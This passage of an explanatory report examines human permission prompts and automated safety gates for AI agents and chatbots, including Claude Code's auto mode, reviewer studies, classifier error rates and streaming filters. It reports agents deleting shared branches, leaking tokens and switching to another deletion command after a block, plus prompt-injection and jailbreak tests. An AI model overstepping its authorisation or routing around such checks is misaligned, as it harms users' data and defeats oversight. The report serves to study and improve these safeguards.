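A system can hold every action or only those a checker flags. If it holds only flagged actions, the ones the checker misses go ahead without review. Both approaches depend on the reviewer's judgment, and the best evidence on how well reviewers decide comes from coding agents that ask developers for permission.

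### A permission prompt, step by step

In Claude Code's manual mode, as Anthropic documents it, a request to run a project's tests goes like this:

1. The agent proposes the command "npm test".
2. Claude Code, the program around the model, compares the command with the user's rules. It looks for a matching "deny" rule first, then "ask", then "allow", and the first match decides. It also runs some read-only commands, such as listing files, without asking.
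3. If nothing settles the matter, the agent stops. The developer sees a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, a line saying that it requires approval, and the question "Do you want to proceed?"
4. The developer can answer yes, yes without being asked again about "npm test" commands, yes with a switch to auto mode (where a classifier reviews actions in place of the user), or no.
5. After a yes, the command runs. After a no with a comment, the agent receives the comment as the reason and carries on. A plain no usually ends its turn.

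Three of the four answers let the command run, and two of those also reduce future questions. Choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) also applies to later sessions in the same project, so a careless choice can stay in effect for months.

The approval prompt in this example also contains no verdict on whether the command is dangerous. On some prompts, the developer can press Ctrl+E for an explanation of the command and its risk, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The handbook also recommends five questions to ask before approving, including which files the command touches and whether its effects are reversible. This is good advice, but few people will follow it for a hundred commands a day.

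Even a careful developer can't always tell from the approval prompt what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a clean-up command that deletes a folder of build files in one project, but deletes the source code and its history in another. The effect depends on a file that the approver doesn't see. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, where an ordinary build command runs a malicious component that reads the user's private login key. Some bad approvals therefore happen because the prompt leaves out necessary information, and paying more attention to it wouldn't prevent them.

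### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in support of its decision to make auto mode the default. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

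The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier alone caught 800, and the testers alone caught 6. The rest of this table follows from those figures:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. The testers refused only about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. The commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognise too, so a company can't assume that a second layer of review will catch what the first layer misses.

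Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, where people pay less attention as requests pile up, as they do with repeated warnings. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when the command appeared. If it didn't, the people who got past 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

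Fatigue also can't be the main explanation. Even early in a session, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

### What the experiment measured

The sample is large enough that chance matters little (the margin of error on 13.6% is about two points). The bigger problem is that Anthropic chose the comparison while justifying a product change. It tested clearly dangerous commands, the kind its classifier is designed to block. The classifier missed 11% in this test and 17% of the 52 real cases of overreach mentioned earlier.

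The paid testers also weren't working on their own code, and they may reasonably have thought that a destructive command in an artificial environment couldn't hurt anyone. Developers protecting their own work would probably refuse more commands, though nobody knows how many more. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, which makes their refusal rate for dangerous commands hard to interpret, since someone who refused everything would have scored 100%. In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers refused ordinary commands at the same rate, they were over four times as likely to refuse a dangerous one. That suggests they could tell the difference to some extent, but they refused dangerous commands far too rarely to provide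 much protection.

Most importantly for safety verdicts, the dangerous prompts carried no warning, so the 13.6% figure doesn't measure how often people heed one. The experiment had no third group that saw the same commands with a specific message, such as "This would permanently delete the production database". Until somebody tests such a group, we don't know how many of the 800 commands people would have stopped if they had seen what the classifier detected.

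Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about the security of AI agents, accepted the main conclusion and agreed that people can't safely approve an action every few steps. He noted that the classifier still let 11% through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment with the testers.

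### How people use permission prompts at work

In Anthropic's field data, users approved 97% of permission prompts (an earlier article from the company put the figure at 93%). This rate does not by itself show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe.

Plans offer a more informative comparison. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. They often do so because they would prefer a different design, not because the plan is dangerous, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. Still, the difference suggests that users think about the question when asked to approve a whole approach.

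Many users also avoid the prompts. In a quarter of interactive sessions, users bypass the permission checks from the start. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically. Most of these rules covered general tools such as Python, which can run almost anything. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users auto-approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. If dangerous commands are equally common in every session and people refuse 13.6% of those they are prompted about, bypassing the checks in a quarter of sessions lowers the overall refusal rate to about 10%.

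Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded them and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. But users choose their own mode. In Vorwerck's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), a collection of customer stories on Anthropic's site, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto describes switching out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure. If many people do this, such harm will be more common in manual sessions even if manual review works just as well as auto mode.

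An independent survey supports the idea that approval gets less care than other work. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved seven kinds of agent action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one kind. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote and 67% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

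Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. Perhaps people who approve freely run into more problems. The answers are self-reported, and the sample isn't representative, but a company shouldn't expect a training session about past incidents to stop developers from approving actions without close review.

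### A study in which people refused more

Human reviewers did much better in a smaller experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 American adults from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Its task required 11 of them, and the other 7 went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

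The participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. The overreach included calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 participants allowed and many people might welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. Excluding that action, the participants blocked about 68% of the overreach.

Several differences could explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. The prompts described each action in ordinary language, including the amount of money, the data or the recipient. The session was short, with about eight seconds of decision time per action. Overreach was common (7 of 18 actions), while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long series of ordinary ones. Yan had also asked participants beforehand about their preferences on similar actions, which may have made them more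 alert.

The setup for a second group was the closest to a hold triggered by a checker. A model automatically allowed 8 of the 18 actions and sent the other 10, including all 7 cases of overreach, to the participant. Participants blocked only 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the first group, even though they had fewer decisions to make. However, they saw the same neutral descriptions and weren't told when an action went beyond the task.

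A third group first set rules for four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 81% of them. When the assistant later asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreach. Overall, their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who decided on every action, though the comparison isn't perfect because Yan added some participants to this group without random assignment. An "ask" rule postpones the decision to a time when people may make a worse one.

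These rates give a rough idea of what a hold would do in the hypothetical product from the first section, whose checker correctly flags 900 of 1,000 harmful outputs and wrongly flags 9,990 harmless ones:

| What happens to flagged outputs | Harms prevented | Harmless outputs withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Block them all | 900 | 9,990 |
| Hold, with reviewers like Yan's first group | about 536 | about 590 |
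| Hold, with reviewers like Anthropic's testers | about 122 | unknown |

The middle row is probably optimistic, although it looks like an excellent compromise. Only 8% of the held outputs would be harmful, so reviewers would spend nearly all their time approving outputs, as Anthropic's testers did. At one minute each, the 10,890 reviews would take about 180 hours.

### When human review works

Reviewers do better with fewer decisions that matter more, and experienced users tend to arrange their work this way. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a system in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. The engineer later switched to auto mode but still checks comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at another company requires approval for messages to other people. A vendor chose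 these stories, but Wu and colleagues also found that 65% of developers wanted an agent to check in before it changed critical or security-sensitive code.

Anthropic recommends human review for high-stakes infrastructure, and says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already approves every action carefully. Anthropic's *Permission modes* lists some actions that Claude Code won't approve automatically in any mode. People are more likely to pay real attention to a few such holds than to a prompt for every command.

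A reviewer also needs to see what is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent whose code sometimes contained a defect. When the defective code passed the visible checks, participants fixed only 28 of 71 defects. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they missed. When a check failed and a comment pointed out the problem, they readily identified it. This is the closest evidence that a specific flag would help at the moment of approval, though the flags in the study were always right.

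The extra care didn't last long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when they had seen a visible failure on the task just before, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but a reviewer's attention may fade after a single uneventful case.

Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so this doesn't prove that more time produces better review. Skill also mattered, since advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners fixed 17%. A company won't gain much by giving reviewers more time if they can't recognise the problem.

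#### Automation bias

Showing reviewers the checker's verdict creates a different risk, automation bias, which is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without looking for or weighing the evidence oneself. It can lead reviewers to uphold false flags or release harmful outputs that the checker marked as low risk. The raters described earlier did worse than unassisted raters when the AI gave them a wrong judgement with evidence and reasoning.

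One remedy is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the verdict, but then the verdict can't help them find where to look. A reasonable compromise may be to show the relevant passage or the likely effect first and the score afterwards. Nobody seems to have tested this on held outputs.

Companies can check whether reviewers are paying attention by slipping known harmful cases into the queue, as Anthropic's vendor did, and counting how many the reviewers refuse. They should also add harmless cases with false flags, because otherwise a reviewer who refuses everything will look perfect. The approval rate alone can't distinguish good reviewers from inattentive ones.

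#### The power to say no

A reviewer who spots a problem also needs the authority to act on it, which OpenAI's safety team allegedly lacked in the Tumbler Ridge case.

An agent can get around a refusal by finding another way to do the same thing. In the incidents that Zhong and colleagues collected, agents blocked from using one deletion command used another. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend letting users refuse either a single action or the whole approach. Users are most tempted to choose "Don't ask again" when they are tired, and the researchers advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

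A system can also hold the effects of an agent's work while the agent continues. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. The user makes one decision about visible results instead of dozens about commands. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. This works for files, but nobody can take back a leaked password or a sent email, so actions like these still need a decision in advance.

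### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many used for hiring, credit scoring and education. Ordinary coding assistants and chatbots are usually not classed as high-risk.

The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

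Human oversight should fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so a person doesn't have to approve every output. The law is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two qualified people must generally confirm such a system's identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration and border control.

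These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU postponed its high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

Article 14 sets no minimum for how many harmful outputs an overseer has to catch. A company could install an approval button, train its staff and still have reviewers who refuse only one dangerous action in seven. It is unclear whether regulators would accept that as effective oversight, but a company can measure how many dangerous actions its reviewers refuse by testing them with known cases.

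## Gates that block, replace or reroute

An enforced gate acts on a verdict without waiting for a person, so its mistakes take effect immediately. Claude Code's auto mode is a useful example because Anthropic has published its design and error rates.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic described the design in March 2026, after incidents at the company. Agents had deleted branches (parallel versions of a project's code) from a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a production database. In each case the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour.

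In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the shared server, selects those that match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them. Auto mode has three tiers for deciding whether an action may run:

1. Allow-list: tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading or searching files, run immediately. So do actions the user has approved in advance, except that auto mode suspends rules broad enough to permit almost any command.
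2. Project files: edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because the developer can review them later through version control.
3. Classifier: everything else goes to a separate model, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The deletion reaches the classifier, whose fast stage leans towards blocking and passes anything it flags to the slower reasoning stage. The classifier has more than 20 default rules about what to block, such as sending internal data outside the company. It is also instructed to treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, so auto mode blocks the command.

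The refusal includes a reason, so the agent can carry on, for example by asking the user which branches to delete. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode stops the agent and hands control to the user.

This limit matters because every new attempt gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, in line with Anthropic's measured miss rate, the chance of at least one success would be 43% over three attempts and 98% over 20. The real figures should be lower, because the classifier will usually give similar commands the same verdict.

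Users can overrule many of the blocks. According to Anthropic's current manual, Claude Code notifies the user and lists the blocked action, which the user can approve so that the agent may retry. The user can also give permission in the conversation, but has to name specifically what makes the action dangerous. "You can force-push" doesn't lift the block on overwriting a shared branch, because the user hasn't named the branch. Users can also add restrictions in the conversation, such as "don't push", but these, unlike a written deny rule, can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation.

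In March, an unattended Claude Code run ended when it reached the limit on refusals. Anthropic has since changed this, and Claude Code now refuses the action and lets the agent keep working. A few false positives therefore no longer end an overnight job, but an agent that keeps trying harmful actions can also continue.

### What the reasoning stage gains and loses

Anthropic measured the fast stage alone and then both stages together:

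| | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missed, of 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missed, of 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage receives only commands that the fast stage has flagged. It can clear false alarms but can't catch anything the fast stage missed, so adding it can only raise the miss rate. The increase amounts to only five or six of the 52 real cases, so its size is uncertain.

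In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might have said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to the code) without mentioning overwriting the branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm.

Whether the reasoning stage is worthwhile depends on how common overreach is and how much damage it does. If one command in 1,000 goes beyond what the user authorised, then over 100,000 commands the stage would prevent about 8,100 needless blocks and let through about ten more harmful commands. This is worthwhile unless one of those harmful commands does as much damage as roughly 780 needless retries. An unwanted change in a test folder wouldn't do that much damage, but losing a production database easily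 could, which is a good reason to follow Anthropic's advice and review high-stakes work by hand.

The fast stage would also be hard to use on its own. Its false positive rate is 8.5%, so an agent that did nothing wrong would reach the limit of 20 refusals after about 235 commands. With both stages, the agent would reach it after about 5,000 commands.

### Later tests of auto mode

The March figures are for a classifier that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Claude Sonnet 5, and the classifier also gets more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Later tests used very different material, and their results range from no successful attacks to a miss rate of 81%.

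Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of them with Anthropic, which used them to strengthen the classifier, and withheld others for testing. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on the withheld attacks alone. The new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

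Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hidden instructions in web pages and other material could hijack the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is an excellent result for the whole system but weak evidence that the gate helped, because attempts against the same models without auto mode succeeded only 0.09% of the time. If each model faced all 720 attempts, that is about two successes in 2,160, and a drop from two to zero could easily be chance.

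*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent test from April, reports the worst result. Its 128 requests for server and software maintenance made the user's aim clear but left open exactly what to change, how far the effects could spread or how risky the job was. The agent's responses included 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous ones. More than a third of the 253 were edits to project files, which never reach the classifier. Among the 160 actions that did reach it, the classifier still missed 70% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 32% of the others.

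Ji and colleagues say this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. Their result fits Anthropic's finding that the classifier struggles to judge what a user has agreed to. A team that gives its agents vague instructions should probably expect more misses and more false alarms than Anthropic measured.

### Other ways to enforce a verdict

An agent can try another route after a refusal, but a person who asked a question may have to go without an answer. Some alternatives to refusal preserve more of what the person wanted.

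| Response | What the user sees | What a false positive costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal message | A short refusal or error, or an answer that stops partway | The answer, or the rest of it |
| Masking | The answer with some details replaced by tags | Those details |
| Safer rewrite | A full reply without the dangerous specifics | Useful detail, perhaps without the user noticing |
| Rerouting | An answer from another model | Some quality, and perhaps time |
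| Ending the conversation | A conversation that they can't continue | The answer and the context built up so far |

Masking works when the harm is in a few words. Amazon's Bedrock, for example, can replace personal details with tags such as {NAME}. Wrongly masking a fictional character's name hardly matters, but wrongly masking a phone number the user asked for ruins the answer. Developers should therefore count how often masking removes something the user needed, as well as how often it makes a mistake.

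OpenAI's safe completions are a kind of safer rewrite, but the company trains the behaviour into the model instead of adding a checker afterwards. The method, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within safety limits on the answer. Asked about a dangerous chemical, the model might give general safety information without instructions for making it. OpenAI reported that answers became both safer and more helpful than under its earlier training, which taught the model either to comply or to refuse. Because this method produces no separate verdicts to count, evaluators must measure overblocking by judging whether answers left out something harmless that the user needed.

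Rerouting sends a flagged request to a different model, as some recent Claude models do. A chemist whose harmless question is rerouted still gets an answer, though it may be worse. The refusal rate doesn't include these cases, because the question is still answered. The provider could measure the drop in quality by giving both models the same wrongly flagged questions and comparing the answers. The provider should also tell users about the switch, since they may otherwise trust the weaker model's answer as if it came from the stronger one.

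Ending the conversation is the most drastic response. Claude Code has a tool for this, and a user's own rules can't block it as long as the agent has at least one other tool. Ending the conversation makes some sense when the whole conversation is abusive, but much less for a single bad answer, and it could do real harm if the checker has mistaken a person in crisis for an abusive user.

The guardrail *MAS-Guard* can also give agents feedback without blocking them, for example by asking them to reconsider. It cut the success rate of attacks by 71.5% to 86.3% across three models. These figures combine all its responses, so they don't show how much blocking contributed. The researchers also required agents to remain useful on harmless tasks, but accepted any result above the lower end of the unguarded agents' 95% confidence interval. This standard is lenient if the test is small, because the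 interval will be wide.

### How often a chatbot's gate refuses

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A detector that uses very little compute scores Claude's internal signals as it writes. If that score is high enough, a second language model reads the question and answer together and gives its own score. The system combines the two scores and cuts the answer off if the result is over its threshold.

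Anthropic ran this system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025. The detector sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second model, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The false positive rate was therefore at most about 0.05%, since some of those flags may have been correct.

The paper compares this with 0.38% for the first version, published in 2025. The improvement is probably smaller than that suggests, because the paper's table gives the previous generation a rate of 0.073%. Two intermediate designs flagged even less, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but used at least eight times as much computing power.

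Detection is harder to summarize with one rate because attackers keep adapting until something works. Anthropic had people try to break the system, and they found one high-risk weakness in about 198,000 attempts. A method counted as high-risk only if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, with at least half the harmful detail an unguarded model would give. The count excludes methods that worked on only a few questions.

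Testers of the previous generation found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would yield about four on average, with a more than 10% chance of yielding one or none. The new system may well be harder to break, but this comparison isn't strong evidence that it is.

A low average false positive rate can also hide heavy overblocking of a small group. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of its classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of one set of chemistry questions and 26% of a much harder set. If hard chemistry questions made up one request in 1,000, these errors would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate, which the company would barely notice, but a chemist asking such questions would lose about a quarter of their answers. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes without becoming easier to break, so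 the problem may shrink. A provider should still measure false positives separately for people whose legitimate work most resembles what the gate blocks.

### Why no gate can be perfect for every policy

Better classifiers make fewer mistakes, but for some policies no gate can avoid mistakes entirely. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves exactly which policies these are. The proof treats a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and a guard as a program that always answers "block" or "pass", and it assumes that the model could produce any finite string of text.

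A perfect guard never lets a forbidden output through and never blocks a permitted one. Under these assumptions, such a guard is possible if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can determine, for every string, whether the policy forbids it.

If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the guard. To prove the converse, suppose we have a perfect guard and want to know whether a particular string is forbidden. We can run the model on every prompt, with every setting of its random choices, until it produces that string, and then apply the guard to it. The search always ends because the model can produce any string. The search and the guard together are therefore an algorithm that decides the policy.

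An algorithm can always decide whether an output contains a phrase from a banned list, but not whether a program would ever delete a file. If we add a command that deletes a file to the end of a program that deletes nothing, the new program will delete the file only if the original one finishes. A perfect guard would therefore have to determine whether any given program finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve in general.

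For an undecidable policy, every guard misjudges infinitely many outputs. If a guard misjudged only finitely many, a programmer could add a list of those exceptions, and the corrected guard would decide the policy, which is impossible.

Amer and colleagues show that a guard can make infinitely many errors and still have an error rate arbitrarily close to zero, so none of this implies that guards make frequent mistakes. Suppose a finite list of outputs covers 99.99% of what a model produces. A guard that passes only the permitted outputs on the list would let nothing forbidden through and would wrongly block at most 0.01% of outputs. Such a guard exists for every policy, but no general method can build it when the policy is undecidable.

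Real products also limit the length of an output, so the number of possible outputs is finite and a perfect guard exists in principle, even if it is impractical to build. Developers therefore can't use the theorem to excuse a 17% miss rate. The theorem does rule out a general promise of perfection, and Amer and colleagues recommend that policies state what error rate is acceptable, in what kind of use and against what kind of attacker. The attacker matters because a guard that is almost always right in ordinary use can still fail against someone who searches for its mistakes.

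### Rules that a program can check exactly

Perfect enforcement is easier when a gate monitors actions instead of judging text. A guard that analyzes a program's code can't always determine whether the program will delete a file, but a monitor can stop the program at runtime when it attempts the deletion. This works if the monitor can detect and stop every action, and if the policy specifies which actions are forbidden.

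Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested gates like this in a simulated airline's customer service. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, and its instructions described the airline's policies. But its booking tools carried out any properly formatted request, including a cancellation the policies prohibited. In 78% of the failures, the final booking record was wrong and no tool had reported an error.

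The researchers added four small programs that read the booking database before each change. One checked whether the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken allowed a cancellation. If a change broke a rule, the gate blocked it and gave the agent the reason. The agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat of the experiment found almost the same gain. Blocking improved task performance because a forbidden change usually ruined the booking, and the agent could still find a permitted solution if the gate stopped it in time. (The explanation that came with each refusal may also have helped.)

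The cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its blocks. It worked even when a customer lied about the booking, because it checked the database. The baggage gate was right in only 2 of its 42 blocks. Both gates would always give the same answer for the same input, but a gate with a badly written rule repeats its errors. So a company should audit these gates for false positives, just as it would a classifier.

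A correct block doesn't guarantee that the agent will recover. On one task, the gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five times. In a simulated shop whose tools already enforced their own rules, extra gates didn't help, and a coding mistake in them blocked some valid requests. The approach also needs a second successful test, outside the airline, because the researchers wrote the gates for the same tasks they used to evaluate them.

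Exact gates suit questions that a database can answer, such as whether a ticket is refundable. A product still needs a classifier or a person to judge whether a message is threatening or whether a user meant to authorise a deletion. Auto mode applies fixed rules first and sends what they don't settle to the classifier.

### When people switch the gate off

Amer and colleagues point out that a blocked answer may contain a warning or remedy that somebody needed, so overblocking does harm even while the gate stays on. If users can turn the gate off, overblocking may lead them to do so, and more harmful outputs can then get through.

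The share of harm that an optional gate prevents is its detection rate multiplied by the share of risky use that happens with the gate on. Auto mode's fast stage catches 93.4% of overeager actions, and the full system catches 83%. But the fast stage alone also raises more false alarms, which could lead people to switch it off. If they did so for more than about 11% of risky use, it would prevent less harm than the full system would if everyone kept that on.

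That much switching off is plausible, because users already bypass permission checks in a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions. Anthropic says the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant approval requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May have included a refusal, and the company apparently tolerates this. However, the figure doesn't separate correct refusals from false alarms. This evidence is also about people tired of prompts, who may be more or less patient with a gate that wrongly blocks their work.

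A company can often fix the cause of the false alarms without disabling the gate. By default, auto mode trusts only the project folder and the online repositories already connected to it, so it may block an agent from saving a file to the company's own cloud storage. Anthropic lets organisations list the repositories, storage and web domains they trust. Auto mode then stops blocking agents from sending data to those places, but it may still block them from deleting data there. Engineers who get the same false alarm every day need an easy way to report it to whoever maintains that list, or they will probably turn the gate off.

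## When the verdict is late or missing

A gate can block an output only if the verdict arrives in time. Some verdicts arrive after the user has started reading, and others never arrive.

### "Not flagged" and "not checked"

If Microsoft's Azure filter is down or too slow, the request still completes without filtering, according to the October 2024 text of the company's *Content filtering*. The answer comes with the usual success code and the usual sign that the model finished normally. The only difference is an error object in the filter's results with the text "The contents are not filtered". A program that looks only for flags will find none and show the answer as if it had passed.

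Verdicts go missing for several reasons, and many of them produce no error at all:

| Cause | Example | What the program gets |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout or outage | Azure's filter is down or slow | The answer and an error object |
| Setup mistake | A request to Amazon's Bedrock lacks the tags that one of its checks needs | The answer, no error, and a count of 0 for that check |
| Unsupported format | Azure's filter doesn't cover audio models such as Whisper | Unfiltered output |
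| Unsupported language | Text in a language that the filter's developers didn't test | An ordinary rating, possibly a poor one |
| Undecidable case | The text is too vague to compare with the rules | A result such as "ambiguous" |

The language problem is the hardest to notice, because a "safe" rating looks the same whatever language the answer is in. Microsoft trained and tested its four main harm categories in eight languages and says that quality may vary in others. Bangla is not one of the eight, but an answer in Bangla can still be rated "safe". The program has to detect the language itself and mark such ratings as unreliable.

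A program can avoid this confusion by recording each output as flagged, not flagged, or not checked. Every output should start as "not checked", and only a completed check should change that. Reports should also include the number of outputs not checked. The hypothetical checker from the first section flags 10,890 outputs in a million. If it failed on half of the million, it would flag about half as many, and a chart of flags alone would make the product look safer.

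### Text that appears before its verdict

Chatbots usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. A checker needs enough text to judge, so the provider must either delay the text or show it unchecked.

Microsoft's *Content streaming* explains that, by default, Azure collects a chunk of text, holds it for checking, and releases it if it passes, so the user sees the answer in bursts. Harmful text can still appear, because the first half of a dangerous recipe may look innocent and will already be on the screen when the filter blocks the second half.

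Customers can choose the Asynchronous Filter instead. Azure then sends each token immediately and runs the filter alongside. If the filter finds a violation, Azure stops the answer and sends a signal, which Microsoft guarantees within about 1,000 characters (about 170 words) of the offending text. If the model writes 400 characters a second, it produces those 1,000 characters in 2.5 seconds. A person might read ten words in that time, but a program that receives the answer gets all 1,000 characters.

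In one of Microsoft's Azure examples, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the words start to appear. The filter's first report on the text shows no hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm. A second report on the same text shows copyrighted material, and Azure ends the answer. A program that treated the first report as final would have counted the lyrics as safe. Azure also sends a number, "check_offset", that marks how far the filter has finished checking. It hadn't moved by the first report, so the whole answer was still unverified. In another example, the last report arrives after the message that marks the end of the answer, so a program that stops reading at that message misses the report.

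Azure can stop an answer, but only the customer's application can delete text already on the user's screen. Microsoft strongly recommends that applications act on late reports, for example by redacting the text or showing safety information. It advises customers to choose this mode only if they can redact. It suggests the mode for internal developer tools and creative writing, and the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. Microsoft's commitment to protect customers against copyright claims may not cover text that the filter flags late.

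In November 2023, Microsoft offered the asynchronous mode only to approved customers because users might see harmful text. It is now open to everyone. AI SDK's developer help page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* lists switching to the Asynchronous Filter as a solution that users have reported. A developer who follows this advice to make a chatbot faster also changes its delivery policy, perhaps without realising it.

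Bedrock offers a similar choice and by default also checks text before sending it, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026). OpenAI's inline moderation scores arrive after the last word, later than Azure's signal.

#### What retraction can undo

Removing text from the screen helps if the user hasn't read it yet, and it protects anyone who opens the conversation later. The application should also remove the text from the history that it sends back to the model, or the next answer may build on it. But retraction doesn't help when a user has saved the harmful text as it arrived, and an application that reads answers aloud can't retract what the user has already heard.

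When an output contains wrong information, explaining the error matters more than deleting the text. Someone who has seen an incorrect dose of a medicine may remember the number after it disappears. A message such as "The dose above was wrong" gives them a reason to disregard the number, whereas a blank space may look like a technical fault.

An agent's actions are often harder to undo than its text. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, and a bank may be able to reverse a payment, but a sent email stays with its recipient. A late verdict can also leave more to undo, because an agent that runs ten more commands while it waits for a verdict on the first may leave eleven to reverse. In many products, an agent can therefore stream its explanations before the verdict arrives, but it should wait for the verdict before it runs a command that the program can't fully undo.

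### Checks that can't decide

A checker that works properly may still be unable to reach a verdict. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which compare an answer with a company's written rules, make this unusually easy to see because they return seven kinds of finding.

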